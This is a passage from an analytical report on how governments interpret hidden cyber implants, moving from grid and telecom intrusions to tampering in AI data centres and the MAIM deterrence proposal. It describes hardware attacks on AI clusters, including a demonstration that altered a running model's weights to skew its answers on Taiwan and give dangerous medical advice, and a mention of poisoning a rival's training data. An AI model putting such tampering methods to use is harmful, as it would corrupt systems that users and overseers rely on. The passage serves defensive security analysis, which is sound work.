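| Salt Typhoon, 2024 | Telephone companies; very high | Router access and firmware implants; long-term | No | Press and official reports; US–China rivalry | Espionage | Investigation and removal |
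| Poland, 2025 | Energy sites; low | Wipers and corrupted firmware; weeks, perhaps months | Yes | Polish authorities; war in Ukraine | Sabotage, though one plant suspected an accident | Sanctions, stronger safeguards |
| Caracas, 2026 | City grid; useful for planning a raid | No code made public | Blackout, cause disputed | Trump's remarks and unnamed officials; US raid | Missile damage | Overtaken by the raid |
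| Supermicro, 2018 | Company servers; high | No altered board made public | No | Bloomberg; US–China rivalry | US and UK agencies saw no reason to doubt the denials | Company paid for tests |
| Solar inverters, 2025 | Power equipment; low | Undocumented radios; length unknown | None traced to the radios | Reuters; US–China rivalry | Undecided | Advice to scan equipment |
| Nvidia H20, 2025 | AI chips in China; high | No device made public | No | Chinese regulator; export controls | Suspected back door | Summons, advice not to buy |

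### What moved governments

Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon are the most useful cases to compare because they involved the same two countries and were discovered close together. Washington saw Volt Typhoon as preparation for war and Salt Typhoon as espionage. The main difference was that the telephone companies Salt Typhoon entered hold secrets, unlike the small water utilities Volt Typhoon entered. Lonergan and Poznansky cite reports that Salt Typhoon reached the mobile phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance. Neither hostility between China and the United States nor the hackers' technique can explain why Washington read the two cases differently.

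The SolarWinds break-in of 2020, in which Russian hackers hid a back door in widely used network software, supports the same conclusion. The back door exposed some 18,000 users, and Hollis and van Benthem (2021) note in *What Would Happen If States Started Looking at Cyber Operations* that it let the hackers disable services and restart machines. But the hackers were known only to have copied data, and from far fewer victims, including US government departments, and the episode was treated as espionage. The US government still responded with public blame, indictments and sanctions, so an espionage reading does not guarantee a mild response.

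Closeness to physical controls is harder to separate from information value, because a device like a pump controller moves water and also holds little information worth stealing. Telephone networks help separate the two, because an intruder there can learn a great deal and may also be able to cut off service. Washington concluded that Salt Typhoon was espionage. Microsoft's first report on Volt Typhoon gave more weight to disruption, but it concerned Guam, where American forces would depend on communications in a war. One of Reuters' sources on the solar inverters gave too much weight to closeness to the controls.

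Hostility between countries influenced the reading most where there was the least evidence. American officials took a laptop's visit to an email service for a Russian attack, and the Chinese regulator accused Nvidia without describing a device. But staff at the second heat plant in Poland blamed their contractors, even though there was a war in a neighboring country. National officials are more likely than plant staff to see an incident as part of a dispute with a rival.

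Statements by the intruder had little effect on how governments read the implants. Washington announced its high confidence about Volt Typhoon ten months before the Geneva meeting, and in 2019 the Kremlin dismissed what American officials had told reporters. But a government does seem to need a statement to read an implant as a signal. The American delegation in Geneva saw a warning only after a Chinese official had mentioned Taiwan, and nothing the hackers left in the networks had suggested a warning.

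The cases support Buchanan's view that a victim's reading of an intrusion depends on how much it trusts the intruder and how important the network is. They suggest that it also depends on how much a spy could learn from the target. A dozen public cases are too few to show how much each factor matters. Governments also probably see preparation for war less often than these cases suggest, because a government that finds an ordinary spy can remove the intruder and say nothing.

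### Different readings of the same evidence

One account of the FBI's call to Littleton treats the intrusion as espionage, but a former head of Cyber Command later saw it as preparation for war. The government's view of Dragonfly shifted in the same direction, although prosecutors did not allege that the group had shut anything down. Lonergan and Poznansky write that, as of early 2025, Russia did not appear to have used its access to attack the United States, despite fears that it would when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. This is compatible with espionage, but it is also what one would expect if Russia were saving the access for a direct war with the United States.

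Governments have also complained about things they reportedly do themselves. The United States objected to Chinese access to its utilities after reportedly placing code in Russia's grid, and China accused the United States of prepositioning while denying any link with Volt Typhoon. Governments may also plant malware in allies' infrastructure. *Nation-States and Their Cyber Operations in Planting of Malware in Other Countries* (Chung, 2018) begins with a scene from the film *Snowden* in which the main character says the United States planted malware in Japan's power grid in case Japan ever became an enemy. Chung, a law professor, thinks this "probably" or "certainly" happened, but supports it mostly with general reports that the major powers do such things.

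A government that has planted implants abroad can interpret the ones it finds somewhat better, because it knows that a state can prepare an attack without having decided to launch one. But it will have trouble persuading others that planting implants is intolerable.

### Wargames and surveys

The Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019), by Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano, reports a survey experiment on whether cyber operations make a crisis worse. The participants were about 3,000 adults, split evenly among the United States, Russia and Israel. They advised one of two invented nuclear powers, Green and Purple, in a territorial dispute. The researchers varied whether a cyber incident had helped set off the crisis and whether Green could respond with cyber operations.

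Few people in any of the three countries wanted to escalate (15.8 per cent of Russians, 9.9 per cent of Americans and 5.5 per cent of Israelis), and a cyber incident at the start did not noticeably increase these shares. Americans who chose a proportional response were more likely to pick a show of military force if they had no cyber options (110 people, against 66 with them), which suggests that some used a cyber operation instead of a show of force.

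The same researchers ran a similar crisis as a tabletop exercise with 400 people, about half of them students and a quarter military personnel. Only 20 wanted to escalate, and the share who did stayed between 3 and 7 per cent whether or not participants thought the rival had used cyber operations. In another set of games, described in The Monkey Cage (2018), 18 per cent preferred escalatory cyber attacks.

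The Institute for Defense Analyses objects that research of this kind was not designed to test whether cyber operations calm a crisis, and that saying they do is extrapolation. The objection is sound, because a participant who picks a moderate first move shows what one side might do but not how the other side would interpret it. The results better support the narrower claim that a cyber incident does not make most people want to escalate.

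Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested support for retaliation more directly. In their survey experiment, Americans were less willing to retaliate with force for a cyber attack than for an attack by other means, even when they judged the two about equally serious. This experiment also concerned attacks that had already happened, whereas an unused implant has not yet hurt anyone.

The closest test of an unused implant is a wargame in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023). In total, 580 people played in 115 teams, at places including the US Naval War College, Stanford, and universities and institutes abroad. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear power in conflict with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour seized a disputed region. In the second, it invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

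The researchers gave some teams a way into the neighbour's nuclear command network. They told others that, according to intelligence, the neighbour had such access to their own network, that this access would probably work, and that it could stop them from launching their weapons. Some teams were in both positions and some in neither. A team that knew only of its own weakness was much like a government that has learned of an unused implant.

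These teams did not rush to strike. In the first scenario, 28 per cent put their nuclear forces on alert, the same share as among teams with no cyber access on either side. In the second scenario, they were the least likely group to do so, and none used nuclear weapons. Many players said the weakness made them more cautious, partly because they doubted their weapons would work.

Teams that had access to the neighbour's network behaved more aggressively. Of those whose own network was safe, 21 per cent used nuclear weapons in the second scenario, and 82 per cent used their cyber access. Of those whose own network was also vulnerable, 92 per cent used their access. Nearly a third of the teams without such access still included it in their plans. If real leaders are as keen to use such access, a government that finds an implant during a war has good reason to fear that the intruder is about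 to use it.

Some of the vulnerable teams also gave lower-ranking commanders the authority to launch nuclear weapons, or planned to automate the launch, so that the neighbour could not disarm them by attacking the command network. Acton had feared something similar. Such precautions can make nuclear war more likely even if the victim does not retaliate.

The game has clear limits. Each condition had only about 29 teams, and some of those played only the first scenario, so the 21 per cent who used nuclear weapons in the second scenario were about five teams. Nobody played the neighbour, so teams never saw a reply to their moves. The designers deliberately made the cyber weapon more powerful than a real one was likely to be, and 71 per cent of the players were American. Most importantly for found implants, the teams were told what the access could do and were already in a crisis with the country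 that had it. They never had to decide whether an intruder was a spy or a saboteur, and none of the other experiments tested that decision either.

### Why cyber operations have seldom led to escalation

Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan explain the restraint seen so far in practical terms. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider 2026) summarises their argument that cyber tools are so hard to create and maintain that they are cumbersome for coercion. A leader who wants to retaliate quickly may have no access to a suitable target.

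Other scholars put more weight on how victims react. Jon Lindsay notes that the physical effects of operations like Stuxnet did not last, and Kreps and Schneider think cyber attacks arouse less emotion than more visible uses of force. Lindsay and Joseph Nye suggest that civilian and military systems depend on each other so much that states hesitate to attack them. An article in War on the Rocks points out that victims can more easily absorb cyber operations because they usually destroy less than other attacks.

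Most of these explanations are about damage that has already happened. They are less reassuring about an implant in a power grid, because the victim has to guess how bad the damage would be. The Lonergans' explanation applies better to implants. If access is hard to gain and keep, a victim who removes it takes something valuable from the intruder, and may feel less need to retaliate.

Schneider also warns that restraint may depend on how a network is built. An attacker can be more confident of disabling a nuclear command network that relies on a few central hubs than one with many small nodes and alternative routes, and so has more reason to try. When nuclear and conventional systems share a network, an attack meant for the conventional forces could look like an attempt to disarm the nuclear ones.

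### The legal status of an unused implant

International law has no settled category for an unused implant. It has long left espionage unregulated or exempt, so the victim of an ordinary spying operation has little legal basis for complaint. Lawyers disagree about whether an implant that could also cause damage violates the victim's sovereignty, or even counts as a threat of force.

The most influential guide is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, written by a group of legal experts and published in 2017. According to Chung, the experts agreed that a cyber operation violates another state's sovereignty if it causes physical damage there. They could not agree about operations that cause neither damage nor a loss of function, a category that includes most unused implants. They did consider it a violation for a state's agent to enter another country and load malware from a USB drive. The same code could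 therefore be unlawful if an agent carried it in, but of uncertain legality if it arrived over the internet. Hardware altered abroad and then imported does not clearly match either case.

Some of the disagreement is about sovereignty. Michael Schmitt, who edited the manual, regards it as a rule that states can violate. Gary Corn and Robert Taylor regard it as a principle that should guide states but does not forbid every intrusion. In their view, a hidden implant is lawful unless its effects amount to a use of force or an unlawful intervention, which permits much more prepositioning.

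The UN Charter prohibits both using force and threatening to use it. An implant that has done nothing is hard to call a use of force, because the manual's test compares an operation's scale and effects with those of conventional force. Hollis and van Benthem think the ban on threats deserves more attention. A threat can be implicit, and an implant is already inside the victim's territory, unlike troops massing outside it. They would look closely at intrusions into water-treatment or nuclear plants even if the only evidence was of stolen data.

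It is hard to treat a hidden implant as an unlawful threat, because it conveys no message until someone finds it, and merely acquiring a weapon does not normally count as one. Hollis and van Benthem borrow some tests from an inquiry into the 2008 war in Georgia, which asked whether a show of force was suspiciously timed, unusually large or clearly tied to a political message. The Chinese remarks in Geneva, if the Americans understood them correctly, would tie Volt Typhoon to such a message and strengthen the case that it was a threat. Canada said in 2022 that the ban on threats applies in cyberspace, according to CCDCOE's *Use of force*, but lawyers have not agreed on where the threshold lies.

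The manual also discusses malware, and defects built in during production, that activate later. In the majority view, planting them is an "attack" under the law of armed conflict if the intended harm is serious enough, even if nobody ever activates them. In the minority view, there is no attack until activation. The majority view depends on the intruder's intent, which the victim is trying to work out. It also does not help much in peacetime. Samuel White, in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), points out that the law of armed conflict applies once a conflict exists and does not retroactively cover the preparations. White finds the same gap when a state corrupts the data used to train a rival's AI before a war.

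Victims are therefore unsure how they may respond. interface's *Cyber Red Flags* describes Volt Typhoon as more aggressive than political espionage but short of armed conflict, and warns that the law may not allow coercive countermeasures against such operations. American officials went well beyond any agreed legal position when they told the Chinese in Geneva that the United States could view prepositioning as an act of war. In Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), Jeff Biller, a cyber law specialist at the US Air Force Academy, expects governments to keep avoiding clearer rules because they see strategic value in cyber operations and do not want to limit their own.

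## What tampering in an AI cluster could do and what evidence it would leave

An AI cluster may use thousands of chips to train a single model. Someone who tampered with the hardware could steal the model, stop the training or change how the model behaves. Almost everything the public knows about such tampering comes from researchers who looked for flaws or staged attacks themselves, because neither the Supermicro story nor China's complaint about the H20 produced a device that outsiders could examine.

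### The layers of a cluster

Most of the calculation happens on accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). Their memory holds training data and the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes fast links that connect the accelerators within a rack and a second network that connects the racks. During training, the accelerators constantly exchange results over these networks. Each server also has ordinary processors and a management controller, and the building supplies power and cooling.

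| Layer | What tampering could do | What an investigator could recover |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator chips | Leak data, produce wrong results, stop the chip | Wrong answers to test calculations, altered firmware, differences from the original design |
| Memory | Copy or change data and weights while a model runs | Added hardware; the memory's contents, if the machine is still on |
| Server boards and management controllers | Shut down servers, replace firmware, open a way in for theft | Firmware, unknown accounts, logs, added parts |
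| Network equipment | Copy data in transit, slow or interrupt training | Firmware, settings, records of how much data went where |
| Power and cooling | Stop or damage many machines at once; measuring power use can also reveal secrets | Control software, sensor records, damaged parts |

### Chips and memory

A saboteur with access to a chip's design could add a hidden circuit, known as a hardware Trojan. NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Caution* (2026) mentions a study led by Jason Blocklove that found AI systems like ChatGPT could create Trojans able to leak data or give attackers remote access. So the design work may no longer need a specialist. But an attacker would still have to get the altered design into production unnoticed and the chips to the right customer. Every chip of that model might then contain the Trojan, in which case an investigator who compared two of them would find no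 difference.

Attackers can also corrupt memory without adding any hardware. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some parts of the memory so intensively that bits in neighbouring parts flip. University of Toronto researchers used this method on a GPU's memory to ruin a model with one flipped bit. For the following year, Nvidia recommended error correction, which detects and repairs flipped bits, according to Amir (2026), in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*. In August 2026 an attack called GPUThor defeated error correction on some Nvidia workstation GPUs. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports that on one GPU model it also led to full control of the host computer. The accelerators in large AI clusters generally use a different kind of memory, so the result may not carry over to them. A successful Rowhammer attack would leave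 no foreign part and perhaps no altered file.

Another attack, DDRop, does need extra hardware. Many cloud servers use confidential computing, which encrypts the memory in use so that even someone with physical access to the machine cannot read it. In September 2026, researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google showed how to get around this protection on Intel and AMD processors. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that the researchers put a small circuit board, which cost less than $200 to build, between the processor and its memory. The board discards some of the data that the processor tries to save, and the processor later reads the old data as if it were current. The encryption does not detect this because the old data still decrypts correctly.

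On Intel's system, the researchers used this trick to read and change protected memory. They also overwrote the start-up record that remote customers check before trusting a virtual machine, so one under the attacker's control could pass as safe. The attacker must already control the server's software and needs brief physical access to the server, so a spy abroad would need help from someone on site. The researchers showed two of their results, including reading a victim's memory, only with the Intel system in its default mode.

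DDRop targets the server's main memory, not the accelerator's. But *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) points out that Nvidia's protection for GPUs cannot operate without the Intel or AMD processor's own protection. An attacker who breaks the processor's defences may therefore be able to reach what the GPU is working on.

The researchers copied a victim's memory and then put the original data back, and the victim's virtual machine showed no sign of tampering. An investigator who relied on the server's own report would miss the attack. Opening the case would reveal the board, unless the attacker had returned to remove it.

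### Management controllers

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, HD Moore of runZero disclosed more than a dozen new flaws in management controllers sold by HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei and others. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports that Moore found 86,000 controllers exposed to the internet and that 54 per cent had at least one of the flaws. In a second scan, of more than 120,000 controllers inside company networks, 29 per cent had at least one critical flaw. Many of the flaws require an attacker to log in first, though some smaller ones could help with that.

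Moore counted controllers in company servers generally, so the percentages may not hold for AI clusters. They also don't measure how many controllers anyone has broken into. But AI servers do use such controllers. Nvidia says its DGX H100 system relies on them, and its security team found 18 flaws in a controller firmware package common in modern data centres.

According to Guo and Tomlinson, an intruder who takes over a controller can change how the server starts and may be able to move into the main system, where the data is. They count firmware tampering among the most significant threats to AI data centres, partly because it can survive a disk replacement.

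Investigators have a fair chance of finding evidence here. They can copy the controller's firmware, compare it with the manufacturer's version and look for accounts that nobody recognises. Controllers also record temperature, power use and fan speed, and a sudden drop in power at an odd hour might show when someone shut the servers down. An intruder who has taken over the controller could falsify those records, so copies stored on another machine are more reliable.

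Eclypsium's *Technical Blueprint* (2026) advertises a tool that checks firmware against a database of more than 15 million known good versions. This should catch an implant added after the firmware left the manufacturer. It would be much less useful against a back door in the manufacturer's official release, which is how Havex reached energy companies and how Russian hackers got into SolarWinds customers.

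### Changing a running model

Checking a model's file for alterations before loading it may not be enough, because any component with sufficient privileges can change the weights in memory after the check has passed. The security company Eclypsium published a demonstration of this on 29 October 2026. In its report, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), Eclypsium calls the problem an "integrity gap".

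The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, reports that the researchers remotely altered the model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of China invading Taiwan. In another example, the altered model told a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking medical help at once. Eclypsium said such an attack could take less than a minute and that users would notice nothing. Two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings, and the company briefed the NSA and CISA.

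Eclypsium ran its demonstration on Nvidia's platform but said other hardware was vulnerable too. Nvidia helped with the demonstration, according to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026). An Nvidia spokesperson nevertheless said that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong memory protections effectively block them. Both companies could be right if some operators use those protections and others do not. Eclypsium sells tools for finding this kind of tampering, which gives it a reason to stress the danger.

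The demonstration shows what an attacker could do after gaining privileged access, but not that a foreign state has such access to any AI cluster or that an attacker would need a hardware implant to get it. Geller reports that the easiest target is the host machine that runs the model, including its operating system and graphics drivers. The report also gives an example that would interest an intelligence service more than bad medical advice. A small change could make a code-writing model favour a particular insecure pattern, which hackers could later exploit in the programs it wrote.

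The original file stays intact, so an engineer who restarted the model would load the correct weights again and probably destroy the evidence. It would be better to copy the weights from memory before restarting and compare them with the file. Investigators would then know which weights had changed but little about the purpose of the change, so they would also need to put the same questions to both versions of the model. If the answers differed only on Taiwan, a random fault would be an unlikely explanation.

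### Theft and shutdown

A thief has to get the weights out of the building, and the files are large. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a paper by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, puts frontier models at the terabyte scale, which makes them harder to steal unnoticed than an idea an employee could memorise. At 100 megabits per second, one terabyte takes about 22 hours to send. A thief who tried to hide the transfer by sending only one megabit per second would need about three months. Records of outgoing traffic are therefore some of the best evidence of theft, provided they also cover the separate network that connects the management controllers.

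Disruption can be much faster. Guo and Tomlinson warn that a single failed server can set off a cascade that halts a training run of several weeks. But well-run clusters save their progress regularly and can work around a broken machine. An attacker might cause less obvious damage by slowing the network slightly, because every accelerator that needed the delayed results would have to wait.

An attacker could also target the building's power or cooling. In 2025 Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, described an attack costing as little as $20,000 that could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, saw only a redacted version of the report without the details, so the estimate is hard to assess. The long repair time is plausible, though, because data centres can wait years for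 some parts.

### What a component can show about its purpose

Investigators learn most about a component's purpose from what it cannot do. The Soviet typewriter bugs were clearly for espionage because they could not damage anything. A circuit that makes an accelerator give wrong results but cannot store or send data would just as clearly not be for espionage. It would be active sabotage if it was already spoiling a model's training, or preparation for later sabotage if it was waiting for a date or a command.

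A compromised management controller is much weaker evidence of what the intruder intends, because the same access lets them either install a program that copies weights or switch off every server in a room. Even complete knowledge of the altered firmware might not reveal their intent if the firmware's only function was to let someone in, like the beacons that the NSA hid in routers.

DDRop shows that even a simple circuit can mislead investigators about its purpose. The researchers' board only discards data, so an investigator who found only the board might think it was meant to corrupt the server's work. But the researchers used it with specific software to steal a victim's secrets. An engineer would have to examine the server's software as well before ruling out espionage.

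Records of what the intruder did are usually better evidence of their purpose than the component they tampered with. Large transfers from the servers that store model weights suggest theft, and a stored list of shutdown commands suggests planned disruption. Evidence of one aim doesn't rule out the other, because someone who has stolen a model might keep their access to delay the next one. The implant's location can also help. A cooling controller holds no weights, so an implant there is harder to explain as attempted model theft, although it could be a route to other machines.

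In a shared data centre, an implant's location is weaker evidence of its intended target. Guo and Tomlinson note that a tenant who rents an entire server may be able to tamper with its firmware. The implant could remain when the next tenant arrives. It might have been meant for that tenant, for anyone who rented the machine, or for the data centre's operator.

### Faults, counterfeits and undocumented features

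Hardware in large clusters fails every day and sometimes every hour. Guo and Tomlinson also describe silent data corruption, in which a chip gives a wrong result without reporting an error. Many defective chips pass the factory's tests, and their mistakes can spoil training or make a finished model give bad answers. An engineer who noticed either problem would be right to suspect a defect before sabotage.

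Running the same calculation on several chips would help to distinguish tampering from a defect. If one chip gets it wrong, and still does after being moved to another server, the chip is probably defective. If many chips make errors at the same moment, or only when training a particular model, tampering becomes more likely, though a faulty software update could have the same effect. Engineers could also repeat part of the training from a saved copy of the model on machines they trust. Small differences in the results would prove little, because calculations spread over many chips can vary slightly from run to run even on healthy hardware, and a careful saboteur would try to keep the errors within that range.

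A part that does not match the manufacturer's records may be counterfeit. Osborne reports that counterfeit chips are slipping into global distribution channels. Counterfeiters normally want money, and a cheap copy may fail or behave oddly without giving anyone access. But a counterfeit shows that someone got an unapproved part into the supply chain, and an intelligence service might be able to use the same route.

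Undocumented features are harder to dismiss because they may work as the manufacturer intended. Engineers often build in test and repair functions that the customer's manual does not list. Such a feature can still be dangerous if an outsider learns to use it. The unlisted radios in solar inverters raised this problem, and so would the trackers that US authorities reportedly hid in some server shipments. Investigators can ask the manufacturer what a feature is for, but they would need to check the answer against what the hardware can do.

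### How exposed data centres are

Gladstone's investigators spent a year on their report and visited a leading US technology company's data centre with former special forces soldiers. They concluded that existing data centres could not protect model weights from a capable state. National security officials and data-centre operators told them about two incidents. In one, attackers stole intellectual property from an AI data centre. In the other, an attack on a single component failed but could have shut the site down for months. Perrigo's account does not identify the attackers, companies or component, so it does not establish that a foreign state has tampered with a cluster.

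The report also found that China makes most or all of the supply of many critical components. It predicted that delivery times would lengthen "mysteriously" and said this would be a sign that China was quietly keeping parts for itself. Longer delivery times would be poor evidence of a Chinese plan, because the report also says that the data-centre boom had already created waiting lists of several years.

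OpenAI objected that a former researcher's claims in the report about the company's security appeared outdated. The report acknowledges that security at the leading AI companies had improved somewhat over the previous year.

IAPS is also worried about Chinese-made components, but says attackers could tamper with products made elsewhere too. It consulted 21 experts and concluded that AI data centres were not on track to withstand attacks by the most capable states. It found that defenders were neglecting hardware that attackers alter before installation, including cables, cooling and power equipment. They were also neglecting attacks that work out secrets, such as encryption keys, from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions. Independent researchers have trouble studying such attacks on AI chips because manufacturers keep their designs secret.

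IAPS recommended a security standard for AI data centres, more research funding, and a move away from Chinese components. It also wanted companies to share information about incidents with governments. OpenAI did not report a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was a lone actor without links to a foreign state. A company that makes that judgement by itself cannot see whether the same intruder has been elsewhere. Investigators recognised the attack on Poland's second heat plant because they could see that the same intruder had been elsewhere.

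NIST's draft of July 2026 is a step towards the standard that IAPS wanted. It recommends close monitoring, confidential computing, and a hardware root of trust (a tamper-resistant component that checks software before it runs). These measures would make many attacks harder, though DDRop showed two months later that confidential computing can fail against someone with physical access to the machine. The draft leaves power, cooling, the building and its staff, and the supply chain to a separate project. It says that AI data centres still lack established security standards.

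Physical access to data centres may be easier than expected. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, report that more than 90 per cent of public data centres rent space to several companies at once. Short-term local contractors often replace the servers and could install an altered part. Shah and Feldman cite no case of this in an AI cluster. A national cluster with its own building would avoid some of this risk, but it would still need outside parts and people to fit them. The US Commerce Department drafted limits on Chinese equipment in American data centres, but the Trump administration shelved them in early 2026.

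Engineers who inspect only a sample of the hardware are unlikely to find implants if few servers contain them. Suppose that 10 servers in a cluster of 10,000 contain an implant, and that engineers always recognise it when they open the case. Opening 300 servers at random would give them about a one in four chance of finding an implant. For a 95 per cent chance, they would have to open about 2,600, and the cluster's owner may be reluctant to stop training for long enough to do that without a specific reason for suspicion.

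## Why implants in AI hardware are read differently from grid malware

No government has publicly reported a rival's implant in a national AI cluster, so predictions about how governments would interpret one are based on implants in power grids, telephone companies and routers. AI clusters differ from power grids in ways that could change that interpretation, but most of the differences are matters of degree.

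### Secrets in the cluster

An advanced AI data centre contains specialised chips, proprietary software, training data and model weights, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Littleton's utility had no comparable secrets, which was among the best evidence that Volt Typhoon was preparing for war. That argument would not work for an AI cluster, because spies have an obvious reason to break into one.

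But an implant's purpose is easier to infer when the target holds no secrets. A government can more or less rule out espionage at a water utility, but it can't rule out sabotage at an AI cluster, because a rival with reason to steal a model also has reason to damage it. Brookings lists theft, sabotage and covert access as separate threats to the same facilities. In its view, these facilities differ from older intelligence targets because they concentrate more value in one place and a loss could become a strategic disadvantage more quickly.

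The US government read the Salt Typhoon intrusions into telephone companies as espionage, which suggests that a government might still read an implant in AI hardware the same way. A telephone company is a fairer comparison for an AI cluster than a water utility is, and that comparison makes AI look much less unusual.

### Damage in peacetime

An implant in a power grid is of little use to the state that planted it until a crisis. A blackout is obvious, and causing one in peacetime risks retaliation for a small gain. A state that spoils a rival's training run benefits at once, because the rival's next model arrives late or works badly. The saboteur may also escape blame, since chips in large clusters often fail anyway. Engineers who found an implant in AI hardware would therefore have to consider active sabotage from the start, and check whether it had already damaged any finished models.

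Quiet sabotage may not achieve much, though. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), from a research institute that wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development, points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training and can restore the last good copy. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. A saboteur who expects to cause only a short delay might save the implant for a time when a delay would matter more, so a government that finds it could again read it as preparation for a later attack.

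Even a short delay could be worth causing when two countries are only months apart in AI development. Peacetime sabotage also happens outside AI. Stuxnet damaged centrifuges in peacetime, and the hackers in Poland attacked a country that was not at war. But the temptation is stronger with AI, because the saboteur can gain an advantage without anyone noticing.

### Altered hardware

Volt Typhoon might have got into Littleton's network by accident, through a flaw in a common firewall. Tampering with a server takes more planning. Someone has to find out which server the customer is buying, make a part that works in it, and reach the machine in the factory, in transit or in the data centre. Once investigators have ruled out counterfeits and undocumented features, they can be fairly sure that a capable organisation wanted access to that kind of machine.

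A government that finds a sophisticated implant in AI hardware still won't know why the attacker wanted access. The KGB's typewriter bugs and the routers that the NSA altered in transit both took a great deal of planning, but they were used to collect intelligence. A government that took sophistication as a sign of preparation for war would have misread the typewriter bugs.

Hardware is also harder to clean than software. A utility can change its passwords and reinstall its programs, but the owner of a cluster may have to replace circuit boards. Firmware falls in between, since engineers can rewrite it if they trust the equipment they use. The owner may also have to stop using other machines from the same source until someone has inspected them. If replacements are scarce, discovering the implant leaves the state with less computing power, even if the implant never did anything.

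Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, offer a way to think about this loss. They model AI competition as states building up their own accelerators, electricity, water, data and skilled workers while trying to degrade their rivals'. Some of these take longer to add than others, so a country can have plenty of one and still be held back by a shortage of another. A country that suddenly distrusted its accelerators might be unable to make full use of its power stations and engineers. But the model is qualitative, and Clancy and Naugle leave compromised accelerator supply chains for later versions, so it cannot estimate the size of the loss.

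Compromised software can spread suspicion as widely as tampered hardware. SolarWinds and Havex both reached many customers through trusted suppliers. An altered server, by contrast, may come from a single intercepted shipment, with the manufacturer's other machines unaffected. The difficulty of removal is the more convincing difference, because a software company can send every customer a clean update but a circuit board can't be replaced that way.

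The disruption of removing tampered hardware might make officials either more or less likely to see an attack. Having to switch off part of their most valuable cluster is real damage, and they may be inclined to call it an attack. But if they badly want to keep training, they also have a motive to accept an innocent explanation, much as the staff at the Polish heat plant blamed their contractors.

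### Fewer civilians in danger

An implant in a cluster that only trains models does not threaten the public as Volt Typhoon did, because a failed training run does not cut off anyone's water. A government would therefore have less reason to see the implant as the opening of a war.

This is less true of clusters that run finished models for customers. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than anyone can guard against the risks. If a grid operator relied on a model, someone who could stop or alter that model might endanger the public. Investigators would have to find out what the affected machines were running, which could change during the life of the hardware.

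The lower danger to civilians could also make sabotage more likely, since leaders who would hesitate to cut off a city's water may be less reluctant to ruin a computation. Iran went much further in wartime, when its drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East on 1 March 2026. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the one in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations. These were open attacks during a conflict, so they are weak evidence of how a government would read a hidden component in peacetime.

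### Hidden parts as signals

An implant in AI hardware is even less likely than grid malware to be meant as a signal. An intruder who wanted to be noticed would hardly disguise a part and hide it among the thousands of components in a server. If the intruder revealed it, the victim could search similar machines for the same part, and the intruder might need years to get another one into the supply chain.

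A state might get around this as American officials did with Russia's grid in 2019, by revealing that it had tampered with a rival's AI hardware but not where. The rival would find it very hard to check thousands of servers. But the warning would then come from the announcement rather than from the implant.

A state could also use the damage itself as a warning, by ruining a rival's training run to show that the rival has gone too far. One proposal for AI deterrence includes this idea.

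### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. It is concerned with superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If only one state had superintelligence, it might invent weapons nobody else could match, and might even be able to disarm a nuclear power. Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would never do so. They would also be in danger if it lost control of the AI.

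The proposal's central claim is that rivals will sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance, and that states expecting sabotage will be less willing to start one. The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which states threaten nuclear retaliation after an attack, but under MAIM they threaten to stop a project before it succeeds. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

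The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder. A state first spies on its rival's projects to learn how advanced they are. If it sees a threat, it turns to covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run. The next steps are open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest steps gives the rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to explain the ladder to each other in advance, and to build AI data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

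Hardware implants could be useful on several steps of this ladder. One that copies data would serve espionage, one that corrupts calculations would serve covert sabotage, and one that shuts down servers could be held in reserve for an open attack. If the implant only provided access, the victim would not know which step its rival had reached.

### Enforcement or first strike

Hendrycks and Khoja say a state might, for example, refuse to tolerate a rival using AI to do AI research with no people involved. They call this an intelligence recursion, because each generation of AI would design the next. If a state began one and then found components in its cluster that had been spoiling the work, the rival that put them there could say it was only enforcing a limit. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the state seeking total dominance to be the aggressor, and argue that sabotaging its project can be a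 proportionate act of self-defence.

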